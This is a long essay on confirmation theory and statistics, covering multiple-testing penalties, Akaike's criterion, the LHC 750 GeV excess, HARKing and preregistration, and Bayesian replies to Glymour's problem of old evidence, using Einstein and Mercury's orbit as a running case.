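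That result is sixteen times as probable if link 13 is real as if no link is real. If link 13 had been the only candidate, with a prior of 0.5, its posterior would have been 0.94. But link 13 started out only one-twentieth as probable as the hypothesis that no link is real, so it ends up 16/20 as probable. After allowing for the chance that the real link is one of the nineteen that failed the test, the credence in link 13 is 0.40.

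The likelihoods are the same in both calculations. The only effect of the search is to lower the prior by a factor of twenty, much as Howson lowered the prior of a theory with a constant that could take ten values.

The Bayesian penalty depends on how many rival hypotheses share the prior, whereas Bonferroni's depends on the number of tests. If a paediatrician had good independent reasons to expect link 13 and gave it most of the 0.5, the other nineteen tests would weaken the case for it only slightly. If the twenty links were unrelated questions, each with its own credence of 0.5, the other tests would not weaken it at all. The two approaches agree about Kish's example because nobody had a special reason to expect one pair rather than another.

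It is hard to decide how many rivals a late hypothesis has to share with. The twenty links could be counted because they were listed before the tests began. The inspector would have to estimate how many other explanations would have struck her as equally good, unless she adopts a rule that sets the shares differently, such as by the length of each hypothesis's description.

### Why the best-fitting curve predicts worse

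A scientist who fits a curve with adjustable parameters is also searching through infinitely many hypotheses. If ten measurements follow a straight line except for random errors, the best straight line will miss most of them slightly. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all ten exactly, but only by fitting the errors as well as the line. The next measurement will have a different error, so the polynomial will usually miss it by more than the line does.

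Hitchcock and Sober's account of prediction relies on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. Akaike showed how to estimate, from the data already in hand, how accurately a family of curves will predict new data. The score of a family is

log P(data given the best-fitting curve in the family) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The logarithm is a natural one, so an extra parameter pays for itself only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. Suppose the first term is −20 for the straight line, which has two parameters, and −15 for the polynomial, which has ten. The data are then about 150 times as probable on the polynomial, yet the line has the better score, −22 against −25.

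Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds a theory on the first part and successfully predicts the rest, while Annie has all the data before she begins. Hitchcock and Sober argue that this difference matters only when we can't see both theories and work out their scores. Penny's success is then a sign that she did not overfit, and we have no such sign for Annie. On this view, readers who ask whether the theory or the data came first are using the answer in place of a calculation they can't do.

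Akaike's penalty applies to flexibility within a family of hypotheses. The dirty-strips hypothesis has nothing to adjust, so it receives no penalty. It would still receive none if the inspector had first rejected thirty-nine other explanations that also had nothing to adjust, even though her readers would want to know about them.

### Some hypotheses are safe to read off the data

A severe test, in Mayo's sense, is one that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. The idea applies to both kinds of search. Kish's correlations did not pass such a test, because some pair of variables was likely to look impressive even if no link was real.

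Mayo's class-average example, which she uses against Giere, shows that searching the data for a hypothesis is sometimes harmless. Someone calculates the mean of a class's scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and hypothesizes that this is the class's mean score. The hypothesis comes entirely from the data and was certain to fit them whatever the scores were. It is still as well supported as a hypothesis can be, because it could not have fitted the data if it had been false.

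She applies the same reasoning to the eclipse of 1919, when two British expeditions photographed stars near the sun to test Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend their light by 1.75 arcseconds. Each expedition got a result that supported Einstein, but a further set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, appeared to refute him. The astronomers decided that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror, and discarded that set. Like the inspector, they explained an awkward result afterwards with a convenient hypothesis about faulty equipment. Mayo argues that the evidence nevertheless tested this hypothesis severely. Hudson objected in 2003 that there had been legitimate reasons to doubt the hypothesis, and Mayo answered that the astronomers were right to discard photographs that were at all suspect.

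Hitchcock and Sober complain that Mayo uses one definition of severity for the class average and another for Kish's correlations, though Mayo maintains that they express a single idea. The difference matters a good deal to the inspector. She can be reassured if severity depends on whether this particular hypothesis would have fitted the strips had it been false, because clean strips would have given five positives at most once in 3,125 visits to either kind of kitchen on her list. She has much less reassurance if it depends on whether she would have found some explanation to fit whatever the strips showed.

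Both questions concern how she used the data, and neither depends on the date. Mayo (2017), in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, even reverses the usual preference for new facts. She thinks Mercury's orbit was good evidence for general relativity because astronomers had known about the anomaly for so long. Many had tried to explain it and had come up with only ad hoc explanations, whereas nobody had yet tried to explain the bending of starlight.

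### Hundreds of theories for a particle that did not exist

In December 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva announced that two separate experiments, ATLAS and CMS, had detected slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy of about 750 GeV. That is six times the mass of the Higgs boson. A new particle that decayed into two photons would have explained the excess, but no established theory predicted one.

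Physicists express such results in standard deviations, or sigma, and treat 5 sigma as the threshold for a discovery. The local significance of an excess reflects the chance of a fluctuation that large at one mass, while its global significance reflects the chance of one anywhere in the range they searched. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), one of the first papers to offer an explanation, gives the figures from the announcement as 3.9 sigma local and 2.3 global for ATLAS, and 2.6 local and at most 1.2 global for CMS.

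The CMS result grew stronger when the team added data from earlier runs. Hooper (2023), in *What Makes A Discovery?*, converts the later figures into probabilities. For ATLAS, the chance of such a fluctuation was about 1 in 20,000 at that mass and 1 in 56 at any mass. For CMS, the chances were about 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 18.

Theorists rushed to publish papers on the 750 GeV excess before more data came in, a practice physicists call "ambulance chasing". In *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, Backović (2016) fitted a mathematical model to nine such surges of papers. Backović assumed that interest in a topic and the supply of unused ideas both decline steadily, and forecast 304 papers on the excess by September 2016, give or take 34. Hooper puts the actual number at roughly 500.

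The excess faded in the data the two teams collected in 2016. *The 750 GeV threshold to a new particle world* (2016) had proposed that undiscovered quarks of half that mass were responsible. In a note added after the new results, the paper put the local significance at about 2 sigma and the global significance at about 1 sigma, and accepted that the data were consistent with a statistical fluctuation.

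Nearly all of these theories fitted the excess, because physicists had designed them to. But a theory that needs a new particle can't be more probable than the particle's existence. Hooper recalls that even the most enthusiastic physicists gave the particle no better than an even chance of existing. If 500 rival theories had shared a probability of 0.5, their average probability would have been one in a thousand. Some of the papers were variations on the same idea, so a few theories could have deserved a higher probability, but a good fit to the excess didn't show which ones.

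Hooper also asks why physicists were so cautious. He treats the ATLAS result as a confirmation of the CMS one and multiplies the CMS local probability by the ATLAS global probability, getting about 5 in a million, or 4.6 sigma. This figure allows for the range of masses in one of the searches, but not for the many thousands of other searches at the same collider. If those provided 10,000 opportunities for a chance excess, the probability that one as striking as the 750 GeV excess would appear somewhere rises to about 5%.

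Priors mattered too. In 2012 the same two experiments had reported a particle at 125 GeV with significances of 5.0 and 4.9 sigma, and most physicists almost immediately called it the discovery of the Higgs boson. The evidence was stronger than in 2015, but physicists had also been expecting such a particle for years.

Since priors affect conclusions so much, Hooper wants scientists to state them before new evidence arrives. He suspects that people often start from the conclusion that feels right and unconsciously adjust their priors to reach it. In his own example, he judges possible causes of an unexplained glow of gamma rays from the centre of the galaxy, using his priors as he remembers them from about 2008, before anyone had reported the glow. He puts the probability that dark matter would produce such a signal at 5.6%, and the probability that pulsars would at 10%. If both would explain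 the glow equally well and nothing else would, the credence in dark matter is about 0.36. But Hooper had been publishing on the signal since 2009, so the same unconscious adjustment could have affected his memory of his earlier priors.

### HARKing and preregistration

Everyone who read the 750 GeV papers knew that the excess had come before the hypotheses. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice of hiding that order "HARKing", short for hypothesizing after the results are known. In the classic case, a researcher finds a pattern while exploring the data, fits a hypothesis to it, and writes the paper as if the study had set out to test that hypothesis. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) stresses that researchers can do this unintentionally, since hindsight makes it easy to believe they expected the result all along.

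One of Kerr's objections is that such hypotheses fail Popper's requirement that evidence could have refuted them. Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, points out that Kerr limits this objection to "a narrow, temporal sense". Later data can still refute a hypothesis, even though the data that suggested it may not be able to. The objection is therefore a good reason to give a HARKed hypothesis lower credence, since it has not yet faced a risky test, but no reason to call it untestable. HARKing misleads readers by making them believe that the hypothesis has already faced such a test.

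Psychologists and other social scientists have increasingly turned to preregistration as a remedy. Before a study begins, the researchers publicly file their hypotheses, design and planned analyses, so that others can compare the paper with the plan. Journals go further with "registered reports", in which referees review the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

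Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is not a believable record of how often psychologists guess right. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would have supported only 80% of them. But the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from HARKing. Some of it is probably there because researchers and journals leave negative results unpublished, and some may be there because researchers choose registered reports for the hypotheses they are least sure of.

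Replications also indicate how far to trust the ordinary literature. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports repeat tests of 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. The new studies were typically large enough to detect an effect of the original size more than 99% of the time. They reproduced the original pattern with a significant result for 151 of the claims, or 55%. Possible reasons for the failures include undisclosed searches of the data, unpublished negative results, and real differences between the original studies and the repeats.

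### A study of rigour that had not registered its main claim

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues that seemed to show large benefits from rigorous methods. According to the news story *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, the paper reported that preregistration, large samples and open methods had raised the replicability of 16 findings to 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses. Its authors included some of the best-known advocates of preregistration, among them the executive director of the Center for Open Science.

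The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation that two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, had prompted and that lasted more than seven months. Jessica Hullman reproduces the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). Among other faults, the editors cited a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had said these were preregistered. They also found that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had misstated the hypotheses the study was designed to test. One of the critics wrote in the comments on Hullman's post that the original purpose was to study the "decline effect", the tendency of some findings to shrink when scientists repeat them.

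Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, looked for the preregistrations of its pilot studies and found only a few. She concluded that preregistration does not make results scientifically sound, and she now doubts that the movement promoting such practices is doing good. A statistician replied that a great many published papers have similar faults and that the journal had held this one to an unusually high standard.

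The case also shows preregistration partly working, but a registered plan protects readers only if somebody compares it with the paper. The project's files were public, so the critics could establish that the authors had not registered the main analysis. Before publication, though, two reviewers had complained that the paper said too little about the pilot studies, and the journal published it anyway.

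### The case for hypotheses found in the data

Rubin is more willing than most statisticians to defend researchers who search their data. He discusses p-hacking, which means running several tests and reporting only those that gave the desired result. He doesn't deny that p-hacking is a form of bias, but he argues that it doesn't raise the error rate of the reported test. In his view, the 64% familywise rate applies to the claim that at least one of twenty null hypotheses is false. Someone who reports only the thirteenth test makes a claim about the thirteenth hypothesis alone, which had one chance to produce a false success, so its error rate is still 5%. Rubin compares this to testing twenty athletes for drugs. If one tests positive, the other nineteen tests don't make that result less reliable.

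Mayo answers that if a "hunting expedition" was likely to find something impressive by chance, its result does little to rule out chance. The Bayesian calculation for link 13 suggests that Mayo and Rubin are each partly right. As Rubin says, the search doesn't change the likelihoods. But a reader who sees only the thirteenth test will naturally assume that the researcher had some reason to run it, and will give link 13 a prior much higher than one-twentieth of 0.5. As in Keynes's point about prediction, hiding the search makes a hypothesis found by chance look like one with independent grounds.

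Another of Rubin's examples shows a different harm. A researcher compares two groups and gets a p-value of 0.061, then removes one unusual participant and gets 0.032. If the paper reports only the second figure, readers will think the evidence is clearer than it is. If it reports both, as Rubin's model write-up does, they can see that the result is significant only without that participant. Rubin concedes that leaving out null results can bias conclusions about the wider theory.

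Chen makes a more positive case for looking at the data first. He imagines a researcher with a hundred ideas, which vary in true quality as much as the random error in measuring it. If the researcher picks an idea without looking at the data, the estimate of its quality is unbiased, but the idea is only average. Picking the idea that measured best inflates the estimate but yields a much better idea. If quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution, that idea will on average have a measured quality of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8, compared with a true quality of 0 for an idea picked at random. Anyone who knows how the researcher chose the idea can correct the inflation by halving the estimate.

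Chen then adds a complication from Maher. Some theorists are better than others, and making them all commit in advance exposes the bad ones, who could otherwise propose whatever the data favoured. Looking at the data first is better if theorists learn more from the data than the community learns from identifying bad theorists. In one simulation, with numbers Chen chose to favour commitment, theorizing first leads to better published ideas.

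He thinks that in modern economics it is usually better to look at the data first, because data are now plentiful and the weeding out is mostly done. His evidence is an earlier study in which he and two co-authors found that stock-trading strategies from peer-reviewed papers did no better after publication than strategies found by mining the data. This casts doubt on the theories behind the published strategies, but it may not apply to fields with better theories. The model also assumes that new data will eventually test the chosen idea, so it is more useful for deciding which hypothesis to pursue than how much to believe it until then.

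Chen's model implies that preregistration alone does not prevent inflated effects when readers choose papers by their results. Suppose every researcher commits to a theory in advance, but readers have time only for the paper with the largest measured effect. The readers then make the same selection as a single researcher who searches all the data, and the effect they read about is inflated by the same amount. A reader who sees a striking preregistered result should therefore still ask how many other studies could have produced one.

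## How known facts can support a new theory: replies to Glymour since 1980

Correcting for a search of the data makes sense only if data can support a hypothesis someone thought of after seeing them. Statisticians take this for granted. In 1980 Glymour challenged this assumption, at least for Bayesians, by proving that a fact already held certain cannot raise the credence of any hypothesis. He called the result "the absurdity that old evidence cannot confirm a new theory".

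Glymour's examples were Newton's use of Kepler's laws, Einstein's use of Mercury's orbit and Copernicus's use of ancient observations. Copernicus's theory was also old. Pregel (2023) points out in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"* that Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre eighteen centuries earlier. Copernicus showed that this arrangement explains why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. If showing this made the theory more credible, it did so without any new fact or theory.

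Some statisticians deny that there is a problem. In the comments on Mayo's *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, the statistician Bill Jefferys reports that none of the leading Bayesian statisticians he has asked accepts Glymour's argument. He holds that a probability means nothing until one states what it is conditional on, and that one can leave the data out of those conditions even after seeing them. This works well for the restaurant inspector, because five positives have a probability of 1 in 10 billion in her model of a clean kitchen both before and after she reads the strips. But philosophers use credences to describe what somebody actually believes, and the inspector no longer doubts the positives. And no statistical model gives the probability that Mercury would move as it does if Einstein's theory were false.

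### Einstein and Mercury's orbit

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the sun, the perihelion, shifts a little with every circuit. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of the shift, but in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier recognised that some was left over. The excess is about 43 arcseconds per century, roughly an eightieth of a degree. Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, caused the excess, and Hugo von Seeliger later proposed a ring of matter around the sun.

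Einstein knew about the anomaly long before he had a theory that explained it. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein 2022) quotes a letter of December 1907 in which Einstein hoped that his work on gravitation would account for it. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift from an early version of the theory, the *Entwurf* (outline) theory. Their first answer was 1,821 arcseconds, more than three times Mercury's entire observed shift. They had used a mass for the sun that was wrong by a factor of ten, and because the formula squares the mass, correcting it reduced the answer to 18 arcseconds.

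Einstein kept quiet about this failure and held on to the theory for two more years. According to Weinstein, he did so because mistakes in his algebra had led him to believe that its equations also held in a rotating frame of reference. The rotation calculation used the same approximations as the one for Mercury, so he could hope that further terms would supply the missing arcseconds. In autumn 1915 he redid the rotation calculation, found the mistakes and abandoned the outline theory. He published new equations on 4 November, revised them a week later, and on 18 November presented a calculation that gave 43 arcseconds. He told the mathematician David Hilbert that he had derived the result "without any guiding hypotheses".

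The two formulas for the shift per orbit differ only in a number:

outline theory: 1.25π × A / (a(1 − e²))

general relativity: 3π × A / (a(1 − e²))

Here A depends on the sun's mass and the strength of gravity, a is half the length of the orbit, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. Dividing 3 by 1.25 gives 2.4, and 2.4 times 18 is about 43. Astronomers had measured all of these quantities, so Einstein could not have tuned general relativity to fit Mercury, as someone could tune a theory with a free constant.

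But Mercury did play some part in Einstein's choice of theory. He knew that the outline theory gave the wrong figure, and Weinstein thinks that this failure and the rotation problem led him to drop it. The historian Michel Janssen thinks rotation was the main reason. Mayo also thinks that Einstein used the known figure. If he did, he used it to reject a theory rather than to build one, which would weaken the evidence only a little. Besso also worked out the figure for a rival theory by Gunnar Nordström, which failed too, so he and Einstein had checked three theories in all. Suppose a false theory had a 2% chance of landing within an arcsecond of the right answer. The chance that at least one of three false theories would succeed is then about 6%. A reader who knew the whole story should be slightly less impressed than one who knew only the paper of 18 November.

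### When the problem arises

Eells divides the problem by asking whether the theory or the evidence came first, whether somebody designed the theory to explain the evidence, and how much time has passed since.

| Situation | Example | Eells's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The theory came first, and we look back after the evidence has arrived | "Careless" and the five positives, the next morning | The evidence confirmed the theory when it arrived |
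| The evidence came first, and somebody designed the theory to explain it | Dirty strips | The evidence does not confirm the theory, though other virtues may support it |
| The evidence came first, nobody designed the theory to explain it, and the theory is new | Einstein in November 1915 | Something else that Einstein learned confirmed the theory |
| The same, long afterwards | A physicist today | Whatever confirmed the theory then remains part of the evidence for it |

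Later writers call the third case the "dynamic problem" because it concerns a change in someone's opinion. They use "static problem" for the question of why the evidence still counts years later. A solution to one may not solve the other.

Most of the literature is about Einstein's case. The inspector's case is different because she thought of dirty strips to explain the positives. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, agrees with Eells that evidence a theory was invented to explain gives it no further support. He adds that the theory's initial credence already reflects the significance of that evidence. That seems right, so a reply to Glymour helps the inspector only if it shows what credence a theory should have when someone invents it.

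### Imagining that nobody knew the evidence

The most natural reply is that E supports T if learning E would have raised the credence in T, had we not known E already. Colin Howson, for decades a leading defender of subjective Bayesianism, proposed this in 1984. He measured the support as

P(T given E) − P(T)

with both credences calculated from everything the person knows except E. Since E is not part of that knowledge, its probability is below 1 and Glymour's proof no longer applies.

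The calculation is easy in the restaurant case. Suppose the inspector sets the five positives aside and decides she would have given dirty strips a credence of 1%, dividing the rest equally between "clean" and "careless". Putting the positives back raises her credence in dirty strips to 98%. If she starts from 1 in 100,000 instead, it rises to only about 6%. In both cases the positives multiply the odds on dirty strips by about 6,000, so Howson's reply explains very well why they are strong evidence. But it doesn't settle which starting credence she should use, and that determines whether she ends up almost convinced or very doubtful.

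The Mercury case is harder, because we can't remove one fact and leave the rest of our knowledge as it was. Glymour and Eells both object that there may be no definite credence that someone would have had in T or E if they hadn't known E. In some cases, nobody would have thought of T without E. Eells adds the case of someone whose knowledge of E once saved their life, and who would have no credences at all without it.

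According to Pregel, who draws on work by Charles Chihara, removing E means finding a new credence for every claim of the form "E or Q", since someone certain of E is certain of all of them. It also means removing whatever scientists learned only because they knew E, such as the results of experiments that E prompted. Going back to the beliefs of 1859 would remove all this, but nobody's beliefs then were much like Einstein's in 1915. The alternative is to write a history of physics in which no one noticed the anomaly, which Pregel considers practically impossible.

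Garber's more basic objection is that we don't explain why Einstein became more confident of his theory in November 1915 by saying how confident he would have become in different circumstances. Garber therefore accepts some version of Howson's reply for the static problem and rejects it for the dynamic one.

### Two ways to avoid the imaginary history

Eells describes a simpler comparison, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested to him. It uses only a starting set of credences and a list of everything learned since, so nobody has to imagine how science would have gone otherwise. E is part of the evidence for T if the starting credence in T given the whole list is higher than the starting credence in T given the list without E.

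The comparison also removes an oddity in Eells's account, on which E counts as evidence for T if it raised the credence in T when it arrived. In Eells's example, the credence in T starts at 0.5 and is 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F, and 0.8 given both. For someone who learns E first, the credence rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so E counts for T. For someone who learns F first, E lowers the credence from 0.9 to 0.8, so E counts against T. Both end up with the same evidence and the same credence in T, but they disagree about whether E supports T. On Skyrms's comparison, E counts against T for both, because the credence in T is 0.8 with E on the list and 0.9 without it.

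Eells notes that the starting credences need not be ones that anybody ever had. So someone can apply Skyrms's comparison to a hypothesis invented after the evidence, but only if they have given it a retroactive prior, meaning one assigned afterwards as if they had considered the hypothesis before the evidence. Demski notes in *Problem of Old Evidence* that Bayesian analyses typically treat all the hypotheses as if they had been around already. Skyrms's comparison provides a way to use a retroactive prior but no way to choose one.

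In 2021 Fleisher, in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, proposed that the credences we need are ones people actually have. On this view a mind is divided into fragments, each of which serves a particular task. Most people can't think of a country with three u's in its name, but they say yes at once when asked whether "Uruguay" has three. A single list of beliefs can't easily describe someone like this, but two lists can, if each is active for a different question.

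Fleisher describes each fragment by a task, a set of credences, and the background knowledge available for that task. Einstein had one fragment for teaching astronomy, in which he was certain of Mercury's orbit. When he evaluated general relativity, he used another fragment and deliberately left the orbit out of its background knowledge. His credence in the orbit was below 1 in that fragment, so the orbit could raise his credence in the theory. The account also covers a physicist who reconsiders the evidence today, so it addresses both the static and the dynamic problem.

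Without limits on how fragments can differ, anyone could justify any conclusion by using a convenient fragment. Fleisher therefore requires the priors in a person's fragments to be identical, or at least close, as measured by the sum of the squared differences. The background knowledge is harder to constrain. Someone who believes P and that P implies R can't set R aside without giving up one of those beliefs. Fleisher suggests keeping the beliefs with the most explanatory value, and accepts that several choices may be reasonable.

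This describes what scientists do more believably than an imaginary history of physics does, though they still have to make much the same choices. If several versions of Einstein's background knowledge are acceptable, the orbit may support his theory strongly under one and weakly under another. Fleisher also assumes that all of a person's fragments cover the same possibilities. Before dirty strips occurred to the inspector, none of her fragments included them, so she had no prior for them to carry over into a new fragment. Fleisher conjectures that a similar treatment will work for new theories, but does not develop one.

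### Learning that the theory accounts for the facts

Garber's reply to the dynamic problem starts from what Einstein learned in November 1915. Einstein had known about the orbit for years, but he had only just learned that his equations implied it, and perhaps this discovery made him more confident. Similarly, Copernicus would have become more confident by learning of a connection between the observations and the idea of a central sun, both of which he already knew.

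Orthodox Bayesians cannot accept this as it stands, because they require a rational person to know all logical truths already. The requirement comes from the betting argument. If T entails E, it does so in every possible state of the world, so anyone who bets against the entailment is sure to lose. An ideal reasoner reading the equations of general relativity for the first time would have seen what they implied about Mercury. Garber thinks it absurd to call such ignorance irrational. He considers not knowing the smallest prime number above a million no worse than not knowing the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

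Garber drops the requirement by changing what counts as a possible state of the world. Some Bayesians want to describe a robot scientist whose language can express every hypothesis and every proof. Garber compares his own version to a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the few sentences that matter to the problem. One of these can be "T entails E", or X for short. The calculator treats X, like T and E, as a single unit with no internal structure. X is therefore false in some of the possible states, so a credence of 0.4 in X no longer leads to a sure loss.

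X still has to behave like an entailment. Garber therefore adds a condition he calls K*:

P(T and E and X) = P(T and X)

In other words, if T is true and T entails E, then E is true. He proves that someone can satisfy K* and the ordinary rules of probability while being unsure about almost every entailment.

His numerical example shows how a discovery like Einstein's could work. The person is certain of E throughout and divides their credence as follows.

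| | T entails E | T does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The credence in T is 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. When the person learns that T entails E, they drop the right-hand column and scale up the left. The credence in T rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, although E was certain all along.

The calculation shows only that learning X can confirm T. Suppose the top row were 0.08 and 0.32 and the bottom row 0.32 and 0.28. The credences in T and in X would still be 0.4, and K* would still hold, but learning X would lower the credence in T to 0.2. Garber acknowledges that other credences satisfying his conditions would make the discovery of X irrelevant to T or evidence against it. X supports T only if X is more probable when T is true than when T is false, and Garber reports that he could not say in any illuminating way when this should be so.

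### Objections to Garber's model

Eells thinks Garber relaxes the demand for logical knowledge in the wrong place. A person using the calculator must recognise every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", even if it is pages long, but may doubt that everything red is red, because the calculator treats that sentence as a single unit. Eells would prefer to excuse ignorance of a logical truth according to how complex it is, but he doesn't construct a measure of complexity. Excusing the wrong kind of ignorance is a serious fault in a general theory of rational belief. It matters less for Mercury, where the entailment took a page of approximations and even Einstein and Besso got an earlier version wrong by a factor of a hundred.

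John Earman objects, and Fleisher repeats, that the model may describe the wrong evidence. Einstein seems to have regarded Mercury's orbit itself as his evidence, not the fact that his theory implied it. Physics students usually hear that general relativity explains the orbit before they learn much else about the theory, so they never hold a settled credence in it and then discover the connection. They can still cite the orbit as evidence.

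Glymour agreed with much of Garber's reply, which the two had discussed before he published. He accepted that scientists discover a structural connection between theory and evidence, but concluded that the connection is what matters and that degrees of belief are "at best, epiphenomenal", by-products with no effect of their own. In Glymour's own account of the connection, called bootstrapping, a scientist tests a hypothesis by using other parts of the theory to calculate its consequences. Garber replied that such connections are far too easy to find. With a suitably contrived extra assumption, the figures from a sociological survey can become an instance of a law of physics. To explain why this impresses nobody, we need to say how little credence the contrived assumption deserves.

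In a note, Garber also assumes that people can add a new hypothesis at any time and extend their credences to cover it. The new credence is a prior, but it can rest on how the hypothesis is already known to relate to past evidence and to other hypotheses. This fits the inspector's case. She sees at once that dirty strips would explain the positives, so she has nothing to discover later, and her opening credence has to reflect the positives. Garber gives no rule for how much they should contribute.

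### When the discovery should raise confidence

Several philosophers have looked for conditions under which learning X must raise the credence in T. Richard Jeffrey proposed the first in 1983. His crucial assumption was that we should not lose confidence in a theory when we learn that it implies something definite about the phenomenon but don't yet know what. Given this and a few uncontroversial conditions, discovering that the theory implies the truth about the phenomenon must raise our credence in it.

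Eells objects to Jeffrey's assumption on the grounds that a theory which implies more has more chances to be wrong. He also shows that the assumption fails in some ordinary cases. Suppose someone thinks T is as likely to imply the wrong value for Mercury as the right one. If T implies the wrong value, it is false, since the right value is already certain. Learning only that T implies one or the other therefore leaves it with a credence of at most 0.5. Anyone who began with a credence of 0.6 would lose confidence in T, which the assumption rules out.

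Einstein's own case is simpler than this dispute suggests, because his equations were bound to give some figure for Mercury. Earman considered a condition of this kind, that T certainly implies either E or its opposite. In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2020) reject it as a general rule because scientists often don't know whether a theory bears on a fact at all. But a physicist with a new theory of gravitation surely does know that it bears on the planets. In that case T can be true only if the figure comes out right, and so

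P(T given X) = P(T) / P(X)

If Einstein had a credence of 0.3 in the new equations on 4 November, and 0.4 that they would give 43 arcseconds, the calculation should have raised his credence in them to 0.75. The less he expected the agreement, the more his credence should have risen. The inspector was certain from the start that dirty strips would give five positives, so for her P(X) is 1 and her credence that the strips were dirty does not rise.

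Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced entailment with explanation in 2015. They also brought in T's best competitor. Eva and Hartmann report their four conditions:

- T is more probable if it alone explains E than if neither theory does.
- T is more probable if it alone explains E than if only the competitor does.
- T is more probable if both explain E than if only the competitor does.
- T is at least as probable if both explain E as if neither does.

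Whenever these conditions hold, learning that T explains E raises the credence in T. The conditions are easier to accept than Jeffrey's assumption because they don't reward a theory just for being bold. However, Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that this solution and a similar one by Jan Sprenger are either unsound or poorly motivated.

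Eva and Hartmann found a different flaw in the four conditions, which allow credence in T to fall when we learn that T explains E and its competitor does not. Suppose a scientist's credence in T is 0.9 if both theories explain E, 0.5 if only T does, 0.4 if neither does and 0.1 if only the competitor does. These figures meet all four conditions. If the scientist is 70% sure that both theories explain E, and gives 10% to each of the other cases, their credence in T is 0.73. On learning that only T explains E, they should lower it to 0.5. No sensible scientist would lower their credence in T because a rival failed to explain E. Eva and Hartmann prevent this by making T equally probable when both theories explain E and when neither does.

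### Sprenger's combined solution

Sprenger combined Garber's idea with Howson's in 2015. He imagines a scientist who understands the theory but is not a perfect logician and doesn't yet know E, and asks when that scientist, given E, should become more confident of T on learning X. He assumes a version of Garber's condition, and also that if T is false, whether T would have implied E doesn't affect how probable E is. His third condition, a complicated inequality, requires that E not be too probable when T is true but does not account for E. It is easily met if T's truth has no bearing on whether T implies E.

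Suppose this scientist gives T a credence of 0.2 and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that T implies E, whether or not T is true. If T is true and implies E, then E is certain. In every other case, E has a probability of 0.3. Learning E raises the credence in T from 0.2 to 0.35. Learning afterwards that T implies E raises it to 0.45.

Eva and Hartmann doubt that the third condition is always reasonable. For example, if T is "I am at my desk" and E is "It is sunny outside", someone may be almost sure of E while knowing that T does not explain it. They also think Sprenger describes his imaginary scientist too vaguely, since real scientists who understand the same theories often disagree about probabilities.

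Pregel objects that Sprenger has solved the wrong problem, because Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit when he made his discovery, while Sprenger's scientist does not know about it. One could answer that the scientist can learn E first and X later, as in the example above. Pregel replies that if we treat the resulting credences as Einstein's actual ones, Glymour's problem returns and X no longer raises the credence in T. But this reply uses an equation that Pregel derived for a perfect logician, who was certain of X all along. In the example, the scientist is certain of E but still unsure of X when the credence in T rises from 0.35 to 0.45. Pregel's stronger objection is that nobody knows how to reconstruct the credences of a physicist in 1915 who had never heard of Mercury's anomaly.

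Howson eventually gave up on subjective Bayesianism. In a 2017 article that Mayo quotes, he concluded that it "cannot solve the deceptively simple but actually intractable old evidence problem". He also rejected Garber-style solutions. According to Eva and Hartmann, he now held that the problem is easy for objective Bayesians, who derive probabilities from general rules rather than from anyone's opinions. On that view, how much E supports T doesn't depend on who knows E.

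Objective Bayesianism is also the only approach in this debate that could in principle give the inspector a starting credence. If a rule assigns a prior to every hypothesis that anyone can state, it will assign one to dirty strips as soon as she states it. But supporters of the approach don't agree on the rule, and Mayo points out that Howson himself had argued against every version of it for years. He escaped Glymour's problem, but he then had to say which rule is right and why.

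### The only explanation available

Eva and Hartmann think all the replies in Garber's style overlook competing explanations. If a physicist proved that many incompatible theories all explain Mercury's orbit, none of them would gain much. General relativity gained a great deal because nothing else explained the orbit satisfactorily. Vulcan and the ring of matter had also been proposed, but Eva and Hartmann do not count them as serious competitors by 1915.

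They therefore replace X with a different proposition, A: "T is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E." Their model needs only one condition, that T is more probable if A is true than if it is false. People seldom become certain of A, so Eva and Hartmann use Jeffrey conditionalization, as Dellsén did for doubtful data:

new P(T) = P(T given A) × new P(A) + P(T given not-A) × new P(not-A)

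Suppose a physicist's credence in general relativity is 0.7 if it is the only available explanation (A) and 0.2 if it is not. Before Einstein's calculation, the physicist's credence in A is 0.1, so their credence in the theory is 0.25. If the calculation raises their credence in A to 0.8, their credence in the theory rises to 0.6.

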